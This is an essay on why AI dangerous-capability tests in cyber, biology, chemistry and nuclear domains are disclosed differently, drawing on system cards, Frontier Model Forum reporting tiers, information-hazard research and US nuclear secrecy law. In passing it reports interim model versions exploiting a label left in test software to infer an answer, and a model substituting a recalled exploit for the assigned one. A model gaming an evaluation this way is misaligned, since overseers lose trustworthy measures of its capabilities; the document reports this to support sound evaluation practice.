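# Why AI tests for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks are disclosed differently

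## What is published about tests in each domain

AI developers and governments test whether AI models could help someone break into computer systems or build biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. How much they disclose depends heavily on the domain. Tests built on hacking competitions are often published in full, including tasks and solutions. Biologists who write tests mostly keep the questions private. Disclosure of chemical tests falls somewhere in between. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs classified nuclear and radiological tests of AI models.

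The difference matters to anyone outside the companies who has to judge whether a model is safe to release, because they can usually see only the published material.

### Kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, in this case whether it could help cause serious harm. It differs from a safeguard test, which checks whether the model refuses. Because refusals can hide what the model is able to do, capability testers often use a "helpful-only" version with little or no training to refuse, or correct the scores for refusals afterwards.

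The most common form of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same items, so their scores can be compared. Biology benchmarks tend to look like exams. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and safeguards at release, includes a benchmark of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements about it. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The questions are hard enough that 36 virologists averaged 22.1%.

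Cyber testers use a different format, borrowed from hacking competitions. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the player attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string, the flag. Scoring is simple because the player either finds the flag or doesn't. The public benchmark Cybench consists of tasks from these competitions. OpenAI has a private set in the same style, Sandbox Bench, and GPT-6 Astra solved 10 of its 22 challenges.

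Red-teaming is a less structured form of testing, in which people try to get harmful help from the model in any way they like. It mostly produces conversations and expert judgments about them. Uplift studies, the slowest and most expensive form, are experiments that measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. In biology, they can involve novices working in a real laboratory. OpenAI counts earlier uplift studies among its evidence on Astra and acknowledges that new ones could change its conclusion.

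Publishing a test can itself cause harm. An information hazard is the risk that true information will spread and help someone cause harm. For example, a correct explanation of why a virus culture failed would help someone planning a biological attack as much as it would help a vaccine researcher. An attention hazard is the risk that publication will point bad actors to an idea they might have overlooked, and it can arise without any technical detail. A list of the pathogens that most worry experts could be an attention hazard even if every name on it were in a textbook.

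Test writers can get around both problems with proxy questions, which cover knowledge close to the dangerous knowledge but leave out the dangerous part.

### The layers of a test

"Publishing a test" can mean several things, because a developer can release one part and keep the rest. It helps to separate seven layers:

- the fact that the test took place
- the method: how many items, who wrote them, how the scoring works, what tools the model had
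- the items, meaning the questions or tasks themselves
- the answer key, or in cyber the working attack that solves a task
- the transcripts of what the model wrote and did
- the scores
- the threat model, meaning the account of who might do what harm, and by what steps, that led someone to write the test

OpenAI has disclosed only some details of a biology test it built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, that cover five stages of making a biological weapon and focus on knowledge people gain only by working in the field. The system card describes this method and gives the scores and a little of the threat model, but the questions and answer key are private.

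Readers need to know a test's method to interpret its score. Astra scored 63.33% on the Gryphon set, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as its warning line, but it refused many of the questions. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, which OpenAI treats as a cautious upper bound, the score is 90%, above the line. A reader who saw only one of these scores would not know how the company had counted refusals.

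The virology questions have the same problem, but it is milder. OpenAI's own run gave 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio ran the test on a pre-release version of Astra, left refused questions out of the count, and got 57.8%. The difference doesn't matter here because all three figures are above the warning line of 31%.

Transcripts also matter because faults in a test often show up only there. In a protein-design test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to find the one working molecule among five candidates without being told that there was exactly one. Staff who read the transcripts found that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from a label left in the test software. To its credit, OpenAI included this finding in the card. An outsider with only the scores could not have discovered it.

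### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework. In biology and chemistry, a model is "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. In cyber, "Critical" means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cyber, the first of its models to reach that level.

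The company is nevertheless most open about its cyber testing. It says four of its cyber benchmarks are public: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro and SRE-Bench. For each one, the card gives the number of tasks, the material the model starts with and the rule for success. ExploitBench, for instance, consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. An automatic grader checks for 16 signs of progress, the last of which is full control of the program. The model earns full marks on a flaw if any of five attempts gets that far, and Astra scored 100% overall.

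OpenAI has some doubts about the 100% success rate because the flaws are old and public, so they may have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to get in. OpenAI therefore built a private version of the test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ends. Astra's best success rate on that version was 31.5%. The gap is not a reliable measure of contamination, because the newer tasks may also be harder and the two figures may have been scored differently. It is still a reason to keep test items private, separate from any danger in publishing them.

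Gaps in the cyber section are usually there because the software has not been fixed yet. All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected programs during coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the security industry's practice of telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or a deadline.

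OpenAI also withheld details of its most alarming result. Its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and after 12 more hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI published these times and the outcome, but left out the product's name and how the attack worked "to reduce risk to systems that may remain unpatched". In principle, that reason no longer applies once the systems are patched.

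Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran further private test suites. On one, FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor solved 34. The card contains the names of these suites, a line or two on method, and the scores.

OpenAI reports its methods and scores about as fully for biology as for cyber. Four tests relate to the High level: the virology questions, the Gryphon set, and two sets on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. ProtocolQA has 108 questions adapted from a dataset by the research nonprofit FutureHouse. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions on procedures that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work. For each test, OpenAI gives the number of items, the human experts' score, and Astra's score.

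Four more tests are relevant to the Critical level, and all are proxies. In one, the model predicts how single mutations change the function of a well-studied human protein, a task OpenAI does not consider a threat in itself. Astra scored below the warning line on all four. Three of the tests use unpublished experimental data from scientific collaborators.

OpenAI discloses much about its biology testing but withholds most of the test items and answer keys, as well as the details of its threat model, for different reasons. It writes that the Gryphon question set "is uncontaminated" and "has not been published", which concerns the validity of the test. That passage does not call the questions dangerous, though they may well be. The threat model consists of three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker. OpenAI does not share their details "because they may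 pose information hazards", and cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has proposed tiers for sharing such material. Some trusted outside parties did see the scenarios.

The card openly lists three catastrophic scenarios in its cyber threat model: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system with losses in the billions. The list names these threats without explaining how to carry them out. A list of pathogens would do the same, yet OpenAI does not publish one. This may be because everyone already knows that banks and power stations are targets, so the cyber list draws attention to nothing new.

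There is no separate capability test for chemistry. OpenAI says that because biological threats are potentially more severe, "we prioritize our biological capability evaluations and use these as indicators" for the combined biological and chemical category. Astra's High rating for chemical weapons therefore rests on biology tests. The card has no evidence on whether skill at troubleshooting a virology experiment is a good indicator of skill in chemical synthesis.

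The chapter on dangerous capabilities covers biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI's ability to improve itself. It does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons, so a reader cannot tell from it whether OpenAI ran no tests for these risks, left the matter to the government, or has results that it is not allowed to publish.

OpenAI also leaves out some details of its safeguards across the domains. The pages on safeguards are a public summary of a longer internal report, and OpenAI considers the report's other details, including "information potentially useful to attackers", unsuitable for publication.

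### What Anthropic publishes

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, gives a conclusion for each risk area, with a single one for chemical and biological weapons. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to capabilities, CB-1 covers capabilities relating to the synthesis of known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers capabilities relating to new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. It argues that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic does not name the weaknesses in the summary, saying only that they limit how far the model can substitute for "scarce human expertise".

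The summary again presents cyber results as a comparison between models. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card, and Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. The summary's paragraph on the policy's evaluations covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and the risk that the model itself misbehaves, but not nuclear or radiological weapons.

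This summary lists cyber under its own heading, separate from the policy's evaluations. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 seems to be arranged the same way, judging by the commentary on it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The outline that the commentary follows puts biological threats in the policy chapter and cyber in a separate chapter.

The two companies also use some of the same tests. SecureBio's virology questions are part of its Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, lists among its CB-1 evaluations. A private set of questions can therefore serve as a common measure for several developers if its owner lets them use it.

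Anthropic also has rules on how much it omits. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists "redaction scope and transparency" among the subjects on which the company had changed its rules since the previous report.

The table compares the two cards. An executive summary gives much less detail than a chapter of results, so a gap in the last column shows only that the summary does not cover that item.

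| Domain | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: layers disclosed | OpenAI: layers missing, and the reason given | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5: executive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Existence, method and scores; four benchmarks that the company describes as public; threat scenarios in outline | Names of affected software and workings of new attacks (systems may be unpatched); items of private tests (partly to avoid contamination); full transcripts (no reason) | Scores in comparison with earlier models; verdict on novel offensive capabilities |
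| Biological | Existence, method and scores; one question set adapted from a FutureHouse dataset; general threat model | Detailed threat scenarios (information hazards); items and keys of the Gryphon set (described as uncontaminated and unpublished); full transcripts (no reason) | Verdict of CB-1 but not CB-2; comparison with an earlier model |
| Chemical | A rating shared with biology | No separate test (biological threats are potentially more severe) | Verdict shared with biology |
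| Nuclear and radiological | Nothing | No test mentioned (no reason) | No verdict among the policy's evaluations |

### Where the simple picture fails

The usual summary, that cyber tests are open, biological tests secret and nuclear tests classified, describes the items of a test fairly well but the other layers badly. In OpenAI's card, the disclosures for biology and cyber look similar on the tests' existence, method and scores, but differ on the items and the threat model.

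Even for test items, there are exceptions in both directions. In biology and chemistry, FutureHouse has published ProtocolQA questions, and WMDP, a public benchmark of proxy questions, covers both fields as well as cyber. Several of the cyber tests from which OpenAI learned the most about Astra are private: the version of ExploitBench with recent flaws, Sandbox Bench, the attacks on the browser and on an operating system, and Irregular's suites. The US government has also ordered that some cyber tests of AI models be conducted in classified form.

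Chemistry is in the middle only because it has no settled practice. Both cards give chemistry and biology a shared verdict, and OpenAI's has no separate chemistry test to publish or withhold. Having no test is different from keeping one secret, though the two can look the same from outside. This problem applies fully to the nuclear row of the table, where a lack of published information could mean either that a test is classified or that there is no test.

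### Three explanations and four questions

Three explanations could account for the pattern, and more than one of them may be true.

- Disclosure follows the hazard: testers publish where publication does little lasting harm and hold back where it could do a great deal.
- The differences are inherited: each group of testers carries on the habits and laws of its own field, from nuclear secrecy to the security researcher's custom of publishing flaws.
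- Withholding protects the test and its owner: private items keep a test free of contamination and keep its owner in control of it, whatever the hazard.

OpenAI's stated reasons already include the hazard (the biological scenarios and the unpatched software) and the protection of the test (its private version of ExploitBench). Nobody gives inheritance as a reason, but people seldom do give habit as a reason. Four questions divide the explanations:

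- Can anyone repair the harm after disclosure, as a software maker can with a patch?
- Which layers of a test are hazardous, and which could come out safely?
- What does withholding cost in outside checking?
- Do cyber tests close as models grow more dangerous, as they should if the hazard decides what testers publish?

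## The case that disclosure follows the hazard

Under the first explanation, testers decide what to publish by weighing how bad the worst outcome could be, how much the text would help attackers, and how much it would help defenders. The solution to a hacking-competition puzzle is safe to publish because it only gives access to a practice machine and teaches defenders as much as attackers, while a protocol for producing a dangerous pathogen is unsafe to publish because one successful attempt could kill a great many people and the protocol does little to help anyone prevent those deaths.

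The main argument for this view is that it doesn't depend on the domain, so it covers OpenAI's exceptions as well as its usual practice. In the exceptions, the company withheld how Astra's browser attack worked in a cyber test and described a low-threat biology test on protein mutations.

### Expected harm as a formula

A short formula makes the view precise:

expected harm = N × Δp × H × (1 − r)

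N is the number of would-be attackers the publication reaches, and Δp is how much it raises each one's chance of success. Their product is the expected number of extra successful attacks. H is the harm from one successful attack, and r is the share of that harm defenders can prevent.

Risk analysts use similar formulas to rate AI models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attacks per year by the chance that an attack succeeds and the casualties from each success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine cyberattack scenarios using four factors: the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success, and the damage per attack. No single factor mattered most across the scenarios, which is a reason not to judge a publication by severity alone.

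These models measure the danger from an AI system, while the formula above measures the danger from a text. In both cases, only the increase over a baseline counts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with what attackers can do with little or no AI, then estimates what AI adds. For a publication, the baseline is what attackers could do without reading it.

The figures in this table are illustrative. They show how the formula behaves and are not estimates of any real publication.

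| Text published | N | Δp | H | r | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution to a CTF task | 1,000 | 0.0001 | $10 million | 0.9 | $100,000 |
| Pathogen protocol | 10 | 0.0001 | $1 trillion | 0.1 | $900 million |
| Unpatched infrastructure flaw | 1,000 | 0.0001 | $10 billion | 0 | $1 billion |

The CTF solution leads to an expected 0.1 extra successful attacks. At $10 million each, that is $1 million of harm, and defenders avert nine-tenths of it. The pathogen protocol reaches a hundredth as many attackers, but each successful attack does 100,000 times as much harm, and defenders can avert little of it. The infrastructure flaw is slightly worse than the pathogen protocol, even though it belongs to the same domain as the CTF solution.

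What is safe to publish therefore depends on these quantities, and the domain matters only as far as it predicts them. It often does, because software flaws can usually be patched, unlike the vulnerabilities of the human body. But patching also affects what is safe to publish within the cyber domain. If a patch lets operators avert 90% of the harm from the infrastructure flaw, the expected harm falls to $100 million. They would have to avert 99.99% to reduce it to the level of the CTF solution.

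The formula has a serious weakness when H is very large. With the other values in the table unchanged, the pathogen protocol does as much expected harm as the CTF solution if it raises each attacker's chance of success by only about one in 90 million. No experiment could detect an effect that small. This is a good argument for caution with pathogens, but it also lets a tester justify withholding almost anything by imagining a bad enough outcome.

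### What makes knowledge more useful to attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine what raises and lowers most of the terms in this formula, though they don't use the formula itself. They were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Critics drew on the same field to argue that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed the actual model to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published it to show that the delay was futile.

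Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments often work for software flaws because of particular facts about software. Researchers in another field have to check whether the same facts hold there.

A publication helps only attackers who can use its contents and could not have discovered them on their own. A well-equipped state laboratory may already have the knowledge, and an amateur may not be able to follow it, so Δp is close to zero for both. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between them the "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on the kind of material. Ready-made attack code extends it to people with hardly any skill, while an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had extends it to nearly all other capable scientists.

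A tester therefore has to estimate N and Δp separately for each layer of a test. A description of the scoring might reach thousands of people and help almost none of them attack anything, but a working exploit for a live system could help a novice attack it.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common excuse that publication makes no difference because someone else will soon publish the same thing, since a field in which everyone relied on that excuse would publish everything. They also advise against judging a paper only by its present weaknesses, because later work may remove them.

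To judge the benefit to defenders, they consider whether defenders would have had the knowledge anyway, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how easily it can spread. The answers vary a lot between fields. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone build better bunkers. Research on making a virus may likewise offer no prospect of a vaccine.

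Physical locks are a less obvious case. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to abandon the master-key system, which was very expensive and had to be done one building at a time. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. He came from computer security, where publishing a flaw is normal, and Shevlane and Dafoe describe the quarrel as a culture clash. Their example also supports the rival explanation, that people inherit their disclosure habits, because it suggests that a person can carry one field's habits into another where the hazard is different.

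Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from examples rather than measurements. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are harder to change than code. That reason doesn't apply to a model that breaks into software, so their conclusion about AI in general is of little help in judging today's cyber tests, though their list of factors is still useful.

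They also acknowledged leaving out every benefit of publication other than security. A test could therefore be worth publishing even if their framework weighs against publication, for instance because outsiders need it to check a company's safety claims.

### Hazardous information in biology

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), working within biology, reached similar conclusions in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Their three principles are to anticipate the hazard before doing the work, to ask how much the information would help good and bad actors, and to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

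Lewis and colleagues make N and Δp more concrete by describing the likely attackers. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, while one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. Biology lies in between, because money, equipment and hands-on skill hold back different attackers to different degrees. They think defenders can share easily discovered information widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, since those attackers probably have it already. If the attackers are many and unskilled, most of them might never make even an easy discovery on their own.

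Lewis and colleagues also compare hazardous knowledge to a puzzle, in which the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous one to give away. The arithmetic in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows why. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If an attack has three stages with illustrative chances of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.02, its overall chance is 0.0001. A text that makes the first stage certain doubles this to 0.0002, so Δp is 0.0001. A text that instead raises the second stage's chance from 0.01 to 0.1 brings the overall chance to 0.001, so Δp is 0.0009, nine times as large.

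A biology test can therefore be frightening to read but reveal little that would help attackers, if it covers a stage they could already manage. A dull question about laboratory technique may reveal more, which is a problem for anyone who sorts test questions by topic.

Two of the cases Lewis and colleagues discuss show that biology has no single right answer on disclosure. In one, Australian researchers reported in 2001 that a virus they had modified killed mice vaccinated against the original. Someone might have been able to modify smallpox in the same way. Publication helped prompt work on smallpox drugs, which benefited defenders. But the worst possible outcome threatened civilization, and Lewis and colleagues thought disclosure might need stronger reasons in such a case.

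In the second case, secrecy probably did harm. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from attackers, but also from most of the scientists who could have worked on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the organism, their results contradicted the original findings, including the one about antitoxins. The worst outcome would have been a weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, and Lewis and colleagues leaned toward at least limited disclosure. In the formula, withholding lowers Δp but can also lower r.

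Secrecy can also raise N. Lewis and colleagues point out that a public dispute over whether to release a result draws attention to the result and reveals to attackers what experts fear. They note that US concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons program. A tester who announces that a question is too dangerous to publish runs the same risk on a smaller scale.

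More recent work has mostly refined this position. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a gap in the screening of DNA orders to take as few steps as possible toward an actual hazard, because a practical demonstration can make the information more dangerous than a theory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) applies the third principle to an AI test. The study found that language models let people with little training perform at or above expert level. It acknowledges that this finding is an attention hazard but reports it in aggregate and without operational detail, arguing that concealment would hold back safeguards.

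Secrecy poses a harder problem for this view because it makes the view's quantities difficult to estimate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study AI assistance with biological or chemical weapons risk breaking national security laws or treaties, and much of the relevant data is classified. They often test harmless substitutes instead, such as making pharmaceuticals or growing low-risk bacteria. Δp for the real task therefore remains uncertain, and Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution. That caution in turn keeps evidence scarce, which prolongs the uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues also point to a partial solution, which is to place great value on information that clarifies how large a hazard is.

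### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The AI industry's most explicit attempt to apply this reasoning is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*, issued on March 18, 2025. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief sorts information from biological tests into tiers by who should receive it. An asterisk marks items whose tier may change with the test result.

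| Tier | Who receives it | What falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific domain; general methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of human participants; models tested*; example tasks*; method of analysis*; main findings*; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full threat models*; detailed methods; detailed analysis of results*; how testers enhanced the model* |
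| 3 | Only those responsible for safeguards, or who need the information for a decision | Specific weaknesses of a model*; training data; private datasets |

Under the precautionary default, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will not create an information or attention hazard, so whoever wants to publish bears the burden of proof. This standard is stricter than comparing best estimates of harm and benefit, and it suits a domain where H may be enormous and Δp is unknown.

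Even so, the public tier includes a fair amount of information. The Frontier Model Forum wants a report on a benchmark to include one sample question, with dangerous details, such as a virus's name, removed. It also wants reports to state how well models scored on private tests and how well humans did. OpenAI's card for Astra largely fits the scheme.

The asterisks allow for hazards that a fixed list would miss. For example, testers would normally name the model they tested, but the Forum advises against publishing that information if the results show an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A general finding can also be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new threat. Conversely, details of a weakness may go to a wider group once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

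The tiers reflect commercial interests as well as the hazard. The Forum lets testers withhold a method from the public because it is proprietary or because it is sensitive, and it gives commercial concerns as one reason for keeping training data private. A reader who sees only that something is missing can't tell which reason applied.

The brief records two disagreements among the experts the Forum consulted. One is over how much to reveal about enhancements, the extra training, tools or software that testers give a model to bring out its full ability. Many experts wanted these details to be public, because a low score means little if nobody tried hard to raise it. Others worried that the details would show attackers how to get more out of a model. The Forum found too little agreement to put enhancements in Tier 1. As a compromise, it suggests that developers might publish the hours they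 spent or the general approach, such as giving the model tools.

The other disagreement is over how much a developer should disclose when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Some experts want more openness about such claims in all categories. They argue that the results give attackers less to work with, because the tester has already looked for the capability and not found it, and that outsiders need the details to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, however, testers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

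This argument is sound for scores and transcripts, but weaker for questions and answer keys. Publishing a question with its correct answer helps an attacker whether or not the model got it right. The model may also have failed only because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. In that case, the experts who want enhancements made public have the better argument, since an outsider would need those details to spot the mistake.

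Whether to publish full threat models is also disputed. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) argues for releasing them in software security, where outside readers may notice a threat that the maker missed. It accepts that attackers may notice the threat too, but treats the omission as a flaw that the maker must eventually fix. This argument is persuasive if the maker can fix the flaw, but much less so if the threat is a pathogen without a treatment. For AI risk models in general, participants in a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favored something closer to the Forum's approach. They would share broad insights widely and restrict detailed scenarios and parameters to trusted technical bodies.

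### Tiers for the other domains

The Frontier Model Forum does not seem to have published the same kind of document for any other domain. Its *Publications* page, with entries up to July 31, 2026, lists no reporting tiers for cyber, chemical or nuclear tests.

The closest cyber document is the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It covers danger thresholds, types of test and safeguards, and lists nine public benchmarks that member companies have cited in their reports. It discusses public test material mainly as a source of contamination.

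The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, treats the domains more alike. It describes keeping tests private as "increasingly standard" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and for advanced cyber risks. It calls for common disclosure norms under which testers would publish their methods and aggregate results but keep sensitive items private. So far this is a recommendation for future work, not a set of tiers.

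The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a voluntary agreement that its member companies signed in March 2025. The agreement lets them privately exchange information on dangerous capabilities, including those related to CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and use that information to design tests. In practice, this gives them the kind of trusted network that Tier 2 requires, for both cyber and biology.

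Nuclear risk fits the hazard view less well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* reports on workshops held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The discussions covered theft and sabotage at civilian facilities, not weapons development. Participants concluded that an attacker's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. If that is right, few attackers could use a published question about nuclear science, and it would raise most attackers' chances very little. H is so large that the expected harm might still be high, especially if the reader is a government that wants a bomb. But for nonstate attackers, a low Δp weakens the case that the hazard alone explains why nuclear tests are secret. A more direct reason, also raised at the workshops, is that private developers can't get much of the information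 needed to design a realistic test because it is itself sensitive or classified.

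## The case from history: nuclear secrecy law

The second explanation is that testers follow the habits and laws of the fields they come from. Nuclear weapons are a good first case to check, because US law has made most information about their design secret since 1946, no matter who produces it. Someone who writes a nuclear weapons test for an AI model is therefore much less free to publish it than a virologist or hacker is to publish theirs.

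### How nuclear secrecy began

Scientists started nuclear secrecy themselves because they worried that their research could be dangerous. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the US rules, dates the first efforts to February 1939, shortly after chemists in Berlin showed that neutrons could split uranium atoms. The physicist Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, feared that Nazi Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb and urged colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their results. The first attempt failed, partly because of poor communication with the French group. A US government committee later showed no interest in controls, and an admiral observing one of its meetings in April 1940 suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

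By June 1940, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing papers on nuclear fission before publication. It sent the sensitive ones to a few researchers. Journals would print them later with their original dates, so the authors would still get credit for being first.

One of the withheld papers indicated that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and relied on heavy water instead, which they never had enough of. This is close to the best case for secrecy, because very few groups in the world could have used the paper and one of them was working for Nazi Germany. But secrecy also had drawbacks. A Russian expert noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing and concluded that the US had classified the subject, so the silence was an attention hazard. Breit's reluctance to share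 some results probably slowed the American bomb project.

### Restricted Data

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission but kept the strict wartime controls on information, which it now called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the first Act and still applies, defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. Data that the government has declassified is excluded. The 1954 Act also created a second category, later named Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns the military use of weapons and is still classified despite its name.

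Most government secrets are secret only because an official decided to classify them. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* calls this kind of information "born in the open". The president sets the rules for these decisions by executive order, and they apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. If a biologist at a private company writes a dangerous test question, the question is therefore unclassified. Restricted Data, by contrast, is "born secret", which means it is classified without any official's decision, whether it originates in a government laboratory, a company or a student's bedroom.

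A test question about nuclear weapon design, together with its correct answer, may be Restricted Data as soon as someone writes it down, even if the author worked only from library books. A transcript in which a model answers correctly may be Restricted Data too.

The Act is a strong reason to withhold test questions, answer keys and transcripts, but a weaker reason to withhold an overall score. A grader with access to the secrets has to confirm each correct answer, and publishing the result for each question would pass that confirmation on to readers. A single total for a few hundred questions would reveal much less.

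### The Progressive case

The best-known court case on Restricted Data is *United States v. Progressive*. In 1979, the writer Howard Morland prepared an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works, using public information and interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees. The department sued to stop publication. It accepted that the nuclear science was in the public domain, but argued that the article was dangerous because it set out certain concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. According to Zhang and Henderson, the judge granted a preliminary injunction with some apprehension.

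No higher court decided whether the judge was right. While the appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. The ruling is therefore a weak precedent, and Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that it does not bind other courts.

Still, the government's argument that combining public facts can create a secret is a problem for anyone who wants to build a public nuclear benchmark. A benchmark collects scattered knowledge and includes the correct answers, so under that argument a set of questions could be Restricted Data even if each question is harmless on its own. Biologists have the same worry about collecting hazardous facts in one place, but no comparable statute makes such a collection secret.

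### The Nth Country Experiment

Fifteen years before the *Progressive* case, the US government tested how much of a bomb design outsiders could work out without access to secrets. The nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment in the spring of 1964. The name refers to whichever country got the bomb next. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Livermore hired two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and asked them to produce a credible weapon design with computer support but only public information.

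The experiment covered design but not engineering or fabrication, and the design had to have a militarily significant yield. The laboratory's support groups could run experiments for the two physicists, but they too could use only information and techniques from the open literature.

The physicists had no access to secrets, but under the law anything useful they worked out would be Restricted Data, so they needed security clearances to read their own notes.

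After three person-years of work, participants in the 1960s Nth Country Experiment had a nuclear weapon design that the laboratory considered credible. They learned that the device, if built and tested, would be about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb (National Security Archive, 2003). According to a later National Security Archive document collection, the experiment concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, sums up the message of the experiment's report as "essentially no secrets left" in weapon design.

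Some experts at the laboratory were less convinced. According to the Nuclear Museum, the original report included a critique by F.S. Eby and L.S. Germain. They wrote that detailed calculations, using computer codes the two physicists didn't have, disagreed with the physicists' results. Government censors have blacked out so much of the critique that readers can't tell whether the disagreement concerned the size of the explosion or something more basic. These redactions make it hard to check the physicists' results, which are a famous piece of evidence that secrecy achieves little.

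The experiment is a distant forerunner of today's uplift studies, though it had no comparison group. It measured what two capable people could do with a good library, which is the baseline an AI test needs. A model can provide little uplift on a task that a determined physicist could already do in 1967. But the two participants had physics doctorates and help from a weapons laboratory's support groups, so the result doesn't show how more typical outsiders would have done.

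### AI models and the Atomic Energy Act

Zhang and Henderson argue that, under this law, an AI model that writes instructions for a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the answer together from public sources as Morland did. They also think the government could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs, or ask a court to block a release.

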